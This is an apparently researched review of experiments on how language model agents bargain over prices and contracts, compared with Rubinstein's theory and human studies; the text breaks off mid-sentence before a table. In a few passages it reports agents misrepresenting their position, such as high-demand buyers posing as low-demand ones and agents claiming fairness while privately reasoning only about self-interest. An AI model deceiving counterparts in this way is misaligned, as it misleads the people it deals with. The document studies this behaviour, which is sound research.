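# How language model agents bargain in multi-round negotiations

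## Bargaining when delay is costly, and how language models are tested on it

Language model agents are programs that use large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have had these agents bargain over prices, contracts and sums of money, with one another and with people, and have recorded their offers and the deals they reach. Most of the experiments used models that their developers have since replaced, so the results may not hold for newer versions.

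Economic theory gives a precise account of how two rational sides should negotiate when both lose something by waiting. In that account, the split depends largely on how patient each side is. Whether language models bargain like the theory's patient negotiators is hard to test, because some behavior that looks like patience, such as long haggling, has little to do with it.

### A sale in which waiting costs money

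Suppose Anna is selling a bicycle that is worth $100 to her and $200 to Ben, who wants to buy it. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each can accept without losing from the deal, and the prices between them form the bargaining range. A sale anywhere in that range creates a total gain of $100, which economists call the surplus, and the price determines how Anna and Ben divide it. At $150 each gains $50, while at $180 Anna gains $80 and Ben gains $20. A sale at $90 or $210 would be a loss-making deal, one that leaves one side worse off than no deal. If a dealer has promised Anna $130, she also has an outside option, which is what she receives if she and Ben don't agree. Her reservation price then rises to $130, and the surplus falls to $70.

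Without the dealer, Anna and Ben take turns making offers. Anna names a price, and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he names a price and Anna answers, and so on with no fixed end. Each refusal delays agreement, and the theory represents the effect of delay with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a bargainer's payoff for each round of delay. A gain of $50 one round from now is worth $45 today to someone with a factor of 0.9, and $20 to someone with a factor of 0.4. Economists call a bargainer patient if their factor is close to 1.

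Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, showed that this game has a single solution if both players are fully rational, know each other's discount factors and never rely on threats that they would not carry out. Where d1 is the factor of the player who proposes first and d2 that of the responder, the first proposer receives this share of the surplus:

(1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

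If Ben rejects Anna's offer, he becomes the proposer one round later, so waiting is worth d2 times the share he can get as proposer. He refuses any offer below that amount and accepts any offer above it. Anna has no reason to offer more, so she offers exactly that amount and he accepts. The same reasoning applies to Anna when Ben proposes. If x is the share Anna keeps when she proposes and y is the share Ben keeps when he proposes, then 1 − x = d2·y and 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the formula.

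| Proposer's discount factor | Responder's discount factor | Proposer's share | Responder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 16% | 84% |

When both factors are 0.9, Anna asks for $152.63. This leaves Ben $47.37, which is 0.9 times the $52.63 he could have had by refusing and making his own proposal. The theory therefore predicts a near-equal split between two equally patient sides. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that John Nash's axioms of 1950 and Rubinstein's game separately justify dividing a surplus in half. A language model that proposes 50–50 in this position is therefore not being irrational, but the proposal is weak evidence of rationality, since an agent that always halves everything would do the same.

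Suppose instead that Anna's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.4. If Anna opens, she asks for $193.75 and takes about 94% of the surplus. Ben accepts the remaining $6.25 because refusing would bring him $15.63 a round later, which is worth $6.25 to him now. If Ben opens, he has to offer $184.38, and Anna gets about 84%. Moving first adds between nine and ten percentage points to her share, and nearly all the rest comes from her ability to wait. A test needs a lopsided case like this one to distinguish a patient bargainer from a fair-minded one.

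The predicted split also depends on the form of the delay cost. Rubinstein also solved a version in which each round of disagreement costs a player a fixed sum instead of a fraction of its payoff. In that version, the proposer takes everything if its cost is lower than the other player's, and keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost per round if its own is higher. This holds even if the two costs differ by only one cent. An experimenter who tells an agent that every round costs it $1 is therefore testing a different prediction from one who tells it that every round shrinks its payoff by 10%.

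### How a patient bargainer would behave

A game's equilibrium benchmark is the split and timing that theory predicts for it. Few experiments on language models match Rubinstein's conditions closely enough for the exact percentages to apply, but the theory also implies some rougher patterns that hold even when the conditions differ considerably.

The most basic prediction is that shares follow relative patience. If Anna's discount factor rises while Ben's stays the same, she should get a larger share, and if only Ben's rises, she should get a smaller one. Raising both from 0.9 to 0.99 should barely change the split, so an experiment that gives both agents the same factor provides very little evidence about whether they respond to it.

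An agent's response to a single offer is a sharper test. Anna, whose discount factor is 0.9 to Ben's 0.4, should turn down an offer of $150, even though it splits the surplus evenly, because refusing is worth $84 to her and accepting is worth only $50. In the same negotiation, Ben should immediately accept a price of $190, because it leaves him a tenth of the surplus and waiting is worth less. An agent that accepts the $150 as Anna or refuses the $190 as Ben is not acting on its discount factor, whatever it writes about being in no hurry.

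When both sides know everything, they should agree on the first offer, since Anna can work out what Ben will accept and a refused offer only wastes money. Delay can be reasonable when information is private. If Anna cannot tell whether Ben's limit is $200 or $120, she may reasonably ask for $170 first and lower her price if he refuses. If his limit is $120, he has to refuse, and she learns something about his limit from the refusal. Some sales will then happen late and others will fall through, even though both parties behave sensibly.

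Many rounds are therefore not evidence of patience. When two extremely patient bargainers have full information, one makes an offer and the other accepts it immediately, because the offer already reflects each side's ability to wait. The literature on language models does not always distinguish patience from the number of rounds. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) use "temporal patience" for the average number of rounds before a negotiation ends. In their experiment the agents' payoffs do not shrink from one round to the next, so an agent loses nothing by staying for another round until the limit of ten comes near. OpenAI's o3 captured the largest share of the surplus in both roles, averaging 6.50 rounds as buyer and 6.86 as seller. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro negotiated for longer, averaging 7.07 rounds, but captured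 less. A long exchange can also occur because an agent makes tiny concessions (moves from its previous offer toward the other side's position) or fails to recognise a good offer.

### What people do

People do not match the benchmark either, which matters when judging a language model. Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, studied people who made alternating offers over sums that lost value with each refusal. The equilibrium for bargainers who care only about money predicted little of what people did. First movers did better whether or not the theory predicted it, and the pattern of refusals and counterproposals was inconsistent with people valuing only their own earnings. A later study with unequal discount factors, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, attributes the outcomes to a mixture of learning, rationality and fairness, including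 a bias toward refusing inequitable offers.

These experiments simulated the cost of waiting by shrinking the payoff. *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024) used real delays. Participants bargained in one sitting, but every refused offer delayed a player's eventual payment by a week or a month, depending on a random assignment that both players knew. Each refusal also had a 25% chance of ending the game. As the theory predicts, players with the weekly delay gained an advantage over players with the monthly one, but it averaged under 3.5% of the sum because about half of all first proposals were equal splits. Close to 75% of the pairs agreed at once. When the experimenters added a week's wait to everybody's payment, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, so it seems to have depended on the chance of being paid immediately.

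Kim and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment that Paola Manzini published in 2001. Manzini measured participants' discount factors and told the first proposers what their opponents' factors were. The proposers' opening offers were essentially uncorrelated with that information. People can evidently read a number describing the other side's patience and not use it strategically. Language models also have to read such a number when they bargain.

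Outside the laboratory, the largest body of evidence comes from eBay's Best Offer feature, which lets a buyer answer a listed price with an offer. Each side could make up to three offers, a limit eBay raised to five in 2017, and each offer expired after 48 hours. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 25 million listings on which buyers made offers. The economics research bureau NBER dates the data to between May 2012 and June 2013. Buyers who later chose slower shipping, which the economists took as a sign of patience, tended to pay lower prices. Exchanges were typically short. About 1.1% reached the limit on offers, and most of those ended without a deal.

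The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) reports that one third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as theory predicts for players with full information. Most of the others ended late or without a deal, which models of private information allow. This seems fairly favourable to the theory, although shipping speed is only a proxy for patience, and patient buyers may differ from hurried ones in other ways. Backus and colleagues also found a strong habit that the theory does not predict. Players often proposed a price halfway between their own last offer and the other side's current one, and these offers were more likely to be accepted than some that would have left the accepting side with more money. *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) reports the same preference for splitting the difference in seven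 very different real-world settings.

A language model that splits the surplus equally may have calculated the equilibrium for equally patient players or may be reproducing what people usually do, and the outcome alone is not enough to tell which.

### The usual experiment on a language model

Experimenters cannot rely on a language model to have a natural preference for money this week over money next month, so in these studies the experimenter or a user writes a discount factor into the agent's instructions. Because the agent has to notice this number and do the arithmetic, the setup resembles the shrinking sums of the older laboratory work more than the real delays that Kim and colleagues imposed.

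*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic games for language models, includes the closest large-scale counterpart to Rubinstein's game. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide $100, $10,000 or $1 million. Each has a discount factor of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 or 1. The researchers also vary whether an agent knows its opponent's discount factor, whether the agents can attach written messages to their offers, and whether the game ends after 12 rounds or after a large number that neither agent knows. These settings produce 384 versions of the game. Thirteen models from 2024 and early 2025 played them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B.

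The discount factors vary enough to test the theory. With factors of 0.95 and 0.8, Rubinstein's formula gives the more patient side 83% when it proposes first and 79% when it proposes second. (When both factors equal 1, delay costs nothing and the formula gives zero over zero, so there is no prediction to check.) The benchmark's efficiency score adds up the two discounted payoffs, so costly delay lowers it. For example, two agents with factors of 0.9 who agree in the third round score 0.81. Its fairness score measures distance from an equal division. A high fairness score may be desirable, but it doesn't show that agents are following the theory, because a pair that followed Rubinstein exactly, with the 0.95 agent proposing to the 0.8 agent, would score only 0.56.

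More often, researchers have the agents haggle over a price with private values and no discounting. Bergemann and colleagues' set-up is typical. Before the conversation starts, each agent receives a system prompt, or standing instruction, with its role as buyer or seller, a description of the item, its reservation price and an explanation of how to compute its gain. Neither agent sees the other's reservation price. The seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and they alternate for at most ten rounds. In 200 of the 600 scenarios, the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, so no price would benefit both and the right outcome is no deal.

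Free conversation makes such a negotiation hard to score. If an agent writes that similar bicycles go for around $140, it may be making an offer, making a tentative suggestion, or talking about the market. Bergemann and colleagues therefore have the agents submit binding offers through a separate command and keep the written messages for persuasion. Other experiments leave everything in free text and extract the prices afterwards. Language seems to matter somewhat even when offers are structured. In the bargaining games of Shapira and colleagues, allowing messages raised efficiency by an estimated 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the other rules.

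The instructions can also produce the behaviour that an experiment then observes. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt includes strategic advice, such as opening aggressively to set an anchor (an early number that pulls later offers toward it) and making smaller concessions as the talks go on, so their results describe models that have had some coaching. They suspect that general training has the opposite effect, because it rewards agreeableness. This problem is known in the wider literature as sycophancy, a model's trained tendency to agree with or please the other party even when this makes it less accurate or worse at its task. Setting a round limit also affects the results, since a known last round gives power to whoever makes the final offer. The extreme case is the ultimatum game, in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

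In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models games with known solutions and asked them for the equilibrium. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 found it reliably. However, a model that can derive an equilibrium when asked may still bargain quite differently when told to sell a bicycle.

A model can be tested against a copy of itself (self-play) or against a different model (cross-play). Self-play is simple to run and isolates the effect of the role, but it cannot show how good a bargainer the model is, because one copy's gain is the other's loss and the model's average share over the two roles is always exactly half. Bergemann and colleagues ran both kinds, with five models in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller. DeepSeek-V3-0324 took a seemingly balanced 51.5% of the surplus when selling to itself, but only 38.2% when selling to o3. Self-play also understated what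 o3 could get as a seller, since it took 67.7% against its own copy and 88.4% against Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Testing a model only against itself can miss some failures entirely. In the scenarios with no bargaining range, GPT-4.1 as seller agreed to a loss-making price in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. Its average over all five opponents was 2.30%, one fifth of that rate, so it must have made almost no loss-making sales to the other four, which included a copy of itself. A study limited to self-play would therefore have found that GPT-4.1 always respects its limit as a seller.

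## How agents respond to a stated cost of delay

The most direct way to test whether language models bargain as the theory describes is to tell an agent what each round of delay costs it, change that number, and see whether the deal changes. *STRIDE* (2024), an early attempt, had a buyer and a seller with random discount factors between 0.5 and 1 alternate price offers for up to three, six or nine steps. It ran ten games per deadline and counted only how often the pair reached the exact equilibrium. This pass-or-fail score treats an agent that responds too weakly to patience the same as one that ignores it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured how far the split moves when the cost of delay changes.

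### A supply contract with announced discount factors

In their experiment, a seller makes goods for $30 a unit and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate over a quantity, which determines the size of the surplus, and a total payment, which determines how they divide it. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, at around 80 units, or low, at around 40. The seller knows only that both are equally likely. The best order is 80 units when demand is high, which creates a surplus of about $2,160, and 40 units when it is low, which creates about $960.

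The agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds, can attach a message to each offer, and earn nothing if they fail to agree. Each agent's prompt gives both sides' discount factors, labeled "patience", and the formula by which profits shrink with delay. Liang and Xu combined four pairs of discount factors with the two levels of demand and the two possible first proposers. They ran each of the 16 combinations 15 times with each of nine models playing against itself, which makes 2,160 negotiations. Further runs, some between different models, bring the total to 9,840.

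The models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini), Google (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B). The first model listed for each company is its flagship, and the last is an older model used as a baseline.

The prompts describe the rules without advising on strategy, except for one sentence: "The proposer gets a larger share of surplus than the responder." In theory, this is false when the proposer is much less patient than the responder. The sentence seems to have had little influence, since buyers averaged 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did.

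For the equilibrium benchmark, Liang and Xu programmed the solution to a 2015 bargaining model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Lu. In this solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side makes its best move given its beliefs and correctly revises those beliefs after seeing what the other side does. The seller doesn't know the level of demand, and a buyer with high demand gains by pretending that it is low, because a seller who knew the truth would ask for more. A seller who moves first offers terms that only a high-demand buyer will accept. A refusal reveals that demand is low, and the seller accepts the buyer's counteroffer in the second round. A buyer who moves first proposes terms that reveal the level of demand, and the deal closes at once. The 2015 solution covers only games that the seller opens, so Liang and Xu derived the solution for games that the buyer opens. On average,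 the benchmark deal takes 1.25 rounds.

### How far the split moved

The table shows results for the nine models in self-play. The last column is the surplus left after discounting, as a percentage of the most the two sides could have created.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share among agents | Rounds | Surplus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
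| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | 3.39 | 74.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | 3.09 | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 | 61.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 | 65.3% |

Between the two most lopsided settings, the buyer's equilibrium share rises by 78 percentage points, from about 13% to about 91%. The buyer's average share in the agents' negotiations rose by 31 points, from 40.2% to 70.9%, or about two fifths of the predicted increase.

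The agents also responded unevenly. When the buyer's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, its loss from a round of delay rises from 10% to 30%, while the seller's stays at 10%. In theory, each side's share is roughly inversely proportional to its loss, so the buyer should get about a quarter of the surplus, but the agents divided it just as they had before. The buyer's share fell only when its factor was 0.4, and then by 11 points, although theory predicts that about two thirds of the decline should occur between 0.9 and 0.7. Lowering the seller's factor from 0.9 to 0.4 had a larger effect, raising the buyer's share by 19 points, about half of the predicted 40.

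The buyer's share varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 30 to 37 points within each setting. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but the factors they considered (patience, demand, first proposer and the model's capability tier) explain only about 15% of the total variation. They left out which company made the model, which had a large effect. When both discount factors were 0.9, buyers averaged 32% among OpenAI's models, 51% among Google's and 70% among Alibaba's. The pooled average of 51.5% almost exactly matches the equilibrium only because these differences cancel out.

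Qwen3-Max can hardly have responded to the stated factors when it played against itself. Its buyers averaged 91.4% of the surplus across the four settings and 90.4% when the factors were equal. Even if they took the whole surplus from the less patient sellers, they must have averaged at least 87% in the two settings where the seller was more patient. Liang and Xu write that all nine models split the surplus more evenly than predicted when the prediction was extreme, but that doesn't describe Qwen3-Max's games against itself well.

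Results were similar in cross-play, where Liang and Xu paired the three flagships with one another in 1,440 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. The buyer's share was 46.1% when the seller was the patient side and 80.6% when the buyer was. This swing of 34.5 points is 44% of the predicted swing. Buyers got more than in self-play whichever side was patient. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to about 67%, roughly half of the predicted swing and the closest any reported pairing came to the theory.

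A buyer should concede less when it is the patient side, but among the flagships in these games, only Gemini-3-Pro clearly did so. It conceded $2.10 per unit when it was the patient side and $7.60 when the seller was. Qwen3-Max conceded between $5.50 and $6.70 whatever the factors were.

A partial response is still more than the human proposers in Manzini's 2001 experiment managed.

### Why agreement came late

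The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of the main negotiations and created 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and only 66.2% of the possible surplus remained after discounting, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark. Liang and Xu report in their abstract that delay loses 21–34%, depending on patience, but their results for the four settings imply losses of between 25% and 39%.

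Some of the impatient buyers' apparent success disappears once delay is taken into account. For a buyer with a discount factor of 0.4, getting 40% of the surplus in the third round is worth the same as getting 6.4% in the first. Accepting the 13% that theory predicts in the first round would have been worth about twice as much.

Agents bargained faster when delay cost more. They took an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, and 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. The same difference appeared when Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers. Speeding up is sensible for agents that are going to haggle anyway, but the theory predicts 1.25 rounds in all four settings. When both factors were 0.9, three quarters of deals should have closed in the first round, but only 8.5% did, and only 0.6% among the flagship models.

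Sellers' opening offers are part of the explanation. A seller who follows the equilibrium opens with terms for the high-demand buyer and learns from the buyer's answer. The agents instead proposed 60.5 units on average, almost exactly halfway between 40 and 80. That quantity suits neither kind of buyer, so the two sides had to work out the right one later. The quantity in a seller's opening offer was only weakly correlated with the final quantity (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

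Buyers made much better opening offers than sellers. They asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to the equilibrium, and their opening quantities had a correlation of 0.91 with the final quantities. Yet negotiations took about as long when the buyer opened (2.97 rounds) as when the seller did (2.99), so the sellers' poor openings can't be the main cause of the delay. When buyers opened, the quantity was more or less settled from the start, and Liang and Xu attribute the remaining rounds to haggling over the price. Patience is supposed to determine the price, so agents who understood each other's discount factors should have saved the most time on that part of the negotiation.

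High-demand buyers also reacted to impatience in a way opposite to what theory predicts. A less patient buyer has more reason to pretend that demand is low, because a seller who learns that it is high can extract more. Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyers' messages and private reasoning and label their strategies. It labeled high-demand buyers as posing as low-demand ones in 17.8% of their turns when both factors were 0.9, and in 9.2% when their own factor was 0.4. Nobody checked the labels against human judgments, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The drop would make sense if the low number led agents to bargain less elaborately.

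More reasoning apparently helped agents close deals sooner. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high, the average length of a negotiation fell from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the surplus left after discounting rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. The buyer's share did not change significantly.

### Taking the discount factor out

Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with prompts that did not mention discount factors, patience or time pressure, and compared them with the 540 in which both factors were 0.9. Without the factors, the average length rose from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, and the proportion of first-round deals halved to 4.3%. The surplus before discounting was practically the same, and the buyer's share rose from 51.5% to 54.1%, which is not statistically significant. The slowdown differed greatly between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash went from 2.77 rounds to 4.62, and Qwen3-Max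 from 3.70 to 3.82.

Liang and Xu conclude that language about discounting acts as a cue for tempo and does not drive their main results. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because it uses the one setting in which both sides are equally patient. In that setting, the theory predicts a nearly even split and the pooled average was already close to even, so removing the discount factors could hardly have changed the division much. In the settings with unequal factors, the same kind of number in the same prompt moved the buyer's share by 31 points.

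The agents may have slowed down because they worked out that longer bargaining is reasonable when delay costs nothing, or because nothing in the prompt suggested that time mattered. The new prompts removed the payoff formula, the word "patience" and every hint of time pressure together, and Liang and Xu did not try to separate the effects of these changes.

### Dividing a shrinking sum

GLEE, a benchmark by Shapira and colleagues, contains about 80,000 games in three families. About 33,700 of these are bargaining games, in which both sides know how much money there is to divide. The 13 models that played them date from 2024 and early 2025. Unlike Liang and Xu's prompts, GLEE's present the cost of delay as inflation. They include the warning "beware of inflation" and the percentage of its value that the money loses each round.

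Each side could have one of four discount factors, so this data could be used to test directly whether more patient agents got more. Shapira and colleagues included the factors in their statistical analysis but reported only the effects of information, messages, the time horizon and the choice of model, so we can't tell from the published results how much an agent gained from a higher factor.

Agents reached less equal splits when they knew each other's discount factors than when the factors were hidden. The fairness score fell by 2.8 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the other rules. A drop of that size is equivalent to moving from an equal split to about 59–41. This is indirect evidence that some agents may have used the other side's impatience to demand more, but it doesn't show that the more patient side gained.

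Knowing the factors also lowered efficiency by 1.2 to 2.9 points, the opposite of what theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that making the factors public lowers efficiency only when agents can send messages, but their estimates show a drop without messages too.

The time horizon also had an effect that theory doesn't predict. Efficiency was 3.0 to 3.7 points higher in games with a distant and unknown end than in games with a known limit of 12 rounds, while fairness differed by less than one point. In theory, if both factors are public, rational agents settle in the first round whether or not the game has a fixed end, so a deadline should change the split but not efficiency.

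Most of these games were probably short, although few can have ended as quickly as the theory requires. Shapira and colleagues count about 45,800 messages in the bargaining games. Half of the configurations allowed messages, with up to one per offer. If the configurations were equally common, that works out to between two and three offers per game. This is close to the three rounds that Liang and Xu's newer models took, though the players in Shapira and colleagues' games had less to negotiate about.

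In Shapira and colleagues' data, flexible machine-learning models predicted payoffs no better than a regression that simply adds up separate effects. In Rubinstein's solution, the effect of one side's discount factor depends strongly on the other's, which flexible models can capture and such a regression cannot. For example, when both factors are 0.8, the proposer gains 16 points if its own factor rises to 0.9, but the same increase gains it nothing against a responder who loses nothing by waiting. The result fits with agents who did not calculate the equilibrium, but it is weak evidence because half of the games hid the factors.

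All these averages also depend on which settings the researchers included. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reuses the data and describes it as controlled evidence, not a field measurement.

### Opponents in the 2026 competition

In August 2026, agents in the GLEE Competition played the same kinds of games against a mixed pool of people, language model agents and rule-based programs. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes an entry that used fixed rules and no language model during play. Srivastava and Aqlan recorded how opponents answered its offers and estimated the lowest share that each would accept. The paper does not name the models behind the opponents, so its results can't be attributed to any particular system.

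Opponents held out for more when delay cost them less. In games with a known last round, where the entry's own discount factor was 0.95, the typical agent with a factor of 1 accepted anything above 51–56% of the money, depending on who had moved first. With a factor of 0.8, the threshold was 28–32%. In Rubinstein's game, which has no fixed end, a responder who loses nothing by waiting would hold out for everything, and one with a factor of 0.8 would accept about 17%. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that the thresholds rise with patience far less steeply than the formula implies. The comparison is rough, since the prediction for a game with a known end also depends on who makes the final offer.

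Opponents also treated an exactly equal split as special. In games with hidden factors and no known end, they accepted 83% of offers that gave them half the money, but 61% of offers that gave them 48%. The cost of waiting can't plausibly explain such a large drop in acceptance over two percentage points of the money.

Holding out against this pool was worthwhile only when delay barely reduced the payoff. At one stage, Srivastava and Aqlan had their program refuse early offers below the median of previous players' earnings. In games where its discount factor was between 0.90 and 0.95, this rule lowered its result by 18 to 31 percentile points relative to other players, so they kept the rule only for factors of at least 0.97. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE (2026)* describes a second entry, in which a conventional solver chose the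 numbers and a language model only wrote the accompanying messages.

### What could explain the weak response

One possibility is that the models understand how patience affects bargaining but apply the principle badly. Gemini-3-Pro is the best example. Liang and Xu report that its private reasoning referred directly to the two sides' patience, and that its first offers in cross-play claimed 82–92% of the surplus. Its smaller concessions as a patient buyer also fit this explanation. The pooled results for a buyer whose factor fell from 0.9 to 0.7 are harder to explain this way, because agents who understood the principle but got the arithmetic wrong should still have shifted the split at least a little. For five of the nine models, buyers facing a patient seller even earned more when their prompts understated their patience.

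A preference for equal division would explain why the splits stayed closer to the middle than they should have, and the opponents' treatment of exact halves in the competition is good evidence for it. In cross-play, GPT-5.2's private reasoning was about fair splits and covering costs. But in 56.5% of the turns that Liang and Xu had a model classify, the agent appealed to fairness in its message while its private reasoning considered only its own interest. An agent trying to be fair in their game could also easily miss the equal split that they measure. A price of $45 is halfway between the seller's cost of $30 and the retail price of $60, but it leaves the buyer only 44% of the surplus when demand is high and 38% when it is low, because the buyer pays for any unsold stock.

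The average could fall near the middle even if no agent preferred fairness. The pooled shares would look much the same if the agents had followed the theory in two fifths of the negotiations and ignored the discount factors in the rest. Some mixture of this kind is likely, because Gemini-3-Pro adjusted its concessions to the stated discount factors and Qwen3-Max did not. The pooled figure of two fifths may therefore not describe how any single model responds to patience.

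## Deadlines, the clock and reasoning back from the last round

A discount factor reduces the gain from a deal every round, while a deadline leaves it unchanged until time runs out and then eliminates whatever the two sides have not agreed on. Theorists use backward induction to predict how rational players respond to a deadline. They work out what would happen in the last round, then what would happen in the round before if both players foresaw that outcome, and so on back to the first offer.

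Suppose two players have three turns to divide 10 indivisible units and get nothing if they don't agree. Player 1 makes an offer on turn 1. Player 2 accepts it or makes a counteroffer on turn 2, and on turn 3 Player 1 can only accept or refuse. Refusing would leave Player 1 with nothing, so Player 1 should accept even one unit. Player 2 can foresee this and should claim 9 units on turn 2. Player 1 can foresee that too, and can do no better on turn 1 than to offer 9 units and keep 1. If the game has only two turns, Player 1 makes the only offer and should keep 9.

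If delay makes a deal worth less, the last offer gives a player less bargaining power the further away it is. When both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the player who opens should get 10% of the surplus in a game with two offers and 91% in a game with three. With 12 offers, the limit in some of GLEE's games, the opener should get 38%, compared with 53% if there is no limit. If delay doesn't reduce the deal's value, whoever makes the last offer should take nearly everything however long the game is. A deadline can therefore affect the split even when the players agree long before it, as Liang and Xu's agents usually did.

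### GPT-4 and the three-turn game

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) tested the final step of this argument on GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview), using NegotiationArena, a platform they had built for bargaining games between language models. In the two-turn game, they gave GPT-4 every possible offer from 0 to 10 units, 20 times each. It accepted almost every offer above zero, as theory predicts. Its private reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name, so it may have recalled the textbook answer.

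Bianchi and colleagues then put GPT-4 in Player 1's position on turn 3 of the longer game. The choice is the same, since refusing still leaves both players with nothing, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as its share got smaller. They conclude that it had learned the rational answer to the standard game and could not fully apply it to a new one. Player 1 also starts the game holding the money, so GPT-4 may have treated an offer of 1 unit as a loss of 9.

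The experimenters chose Player 2's offers, so the test does not show whether GPT-4 would have claimed 9 units in that role. Against an opponent like GPT-4, claiming 9 would have been riskier than the theory assumes.

In the platform's longer game, in which the players divide $100, GPT-4-Turbo did reason back from the end in one example of its private reasoning. Playing second, it accepted an offer of half, partly because on its fourth move it would have to accept or refuse with no further negotiation. The reasoning is sound, but this is a single example chosen by Bianchi and colleagues.

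The size of the sum also affected the split, although in theory it should make no difference. Player 1's share grew with the amount, reaching almost 79% when the players divided $10 billion. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the other player may accept a very large sum immediately even if the division is unfair, and note that people also reject fewer unfair offers when the stakes are high. GPT-4 came closer to the theoretical split with larger sums, but there was no sign that it was reasoning better about the rounds.

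GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest, and later studies have not settled whether newer models do better. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reran the $100 game with models from 2024 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83.35 when it opened against GPT-4.1 mini. This result is consistent with exploiting the last offer, but the study did not compare games of different lengths, and a strong model might do as well against a weak one for other reasons.

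In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and o3-mini in a game where one player had up to five chances to propose a split of $10. When both agents were told to be greedy, about 6% of games ended with no agreement and no money for either side. A responder reasoning back from the fifth round would not let a game end that way, though one following an instruction to be greedy might.

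### The last round in other games

The clearest recent evidence that models respond to a known last round comes from games without bargaining. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. By backward induction, a player should defect in round ten, because the other cannot retaliate afterwards, and therefore in every earlier round as well.

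Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. It evidently adjusted to the last round but did not reason back from it to the ninth, although cooperating until near the end can also be a good strategy against an opponent who might reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. This fits the prediction from reasoning back from the last round, but a model that defects regardless of how many rounds remain would play the same way.

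*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where a group has to fill a shared pool to a target by the tenth round. GPT-5.6 Luna withheld its last contribution in 2% of the cases where the group needed it to reach the target, and in 53% of the cases where the others' fair shares would have been enough.

### A deadline in seconds

An agent can count rounds by reading the conversation. But many real deadlines are set in hours or minutes, and a language model has no internal clock to track them. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) studied how this affects negotiation.

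Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and vacation, and each had a private table of what every option was worth in points. Some trades benefited both sides. For example, the longest vacation gave the candidate 4,000 points and took only 1,200 from the manager, while the earliest start date did the reverse. The best possible contract was worth a combined 23,800 points. Each side also had an outside option worth 4,500 points.

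Each pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. In one condition, the agents learned the limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw the time left at every turn, in a note such as "137 seconds left". The agents had no clock or timer to consult. Sehgal and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of limit and condition. Their main model was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the conversational version that powered ChatGPT when they ran the experiment in November 2025.

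Agents who knew only the limit reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, or 4%. Those who saw the time left reached one in 97 of 300, or 32%. The difference appeared at every limit:

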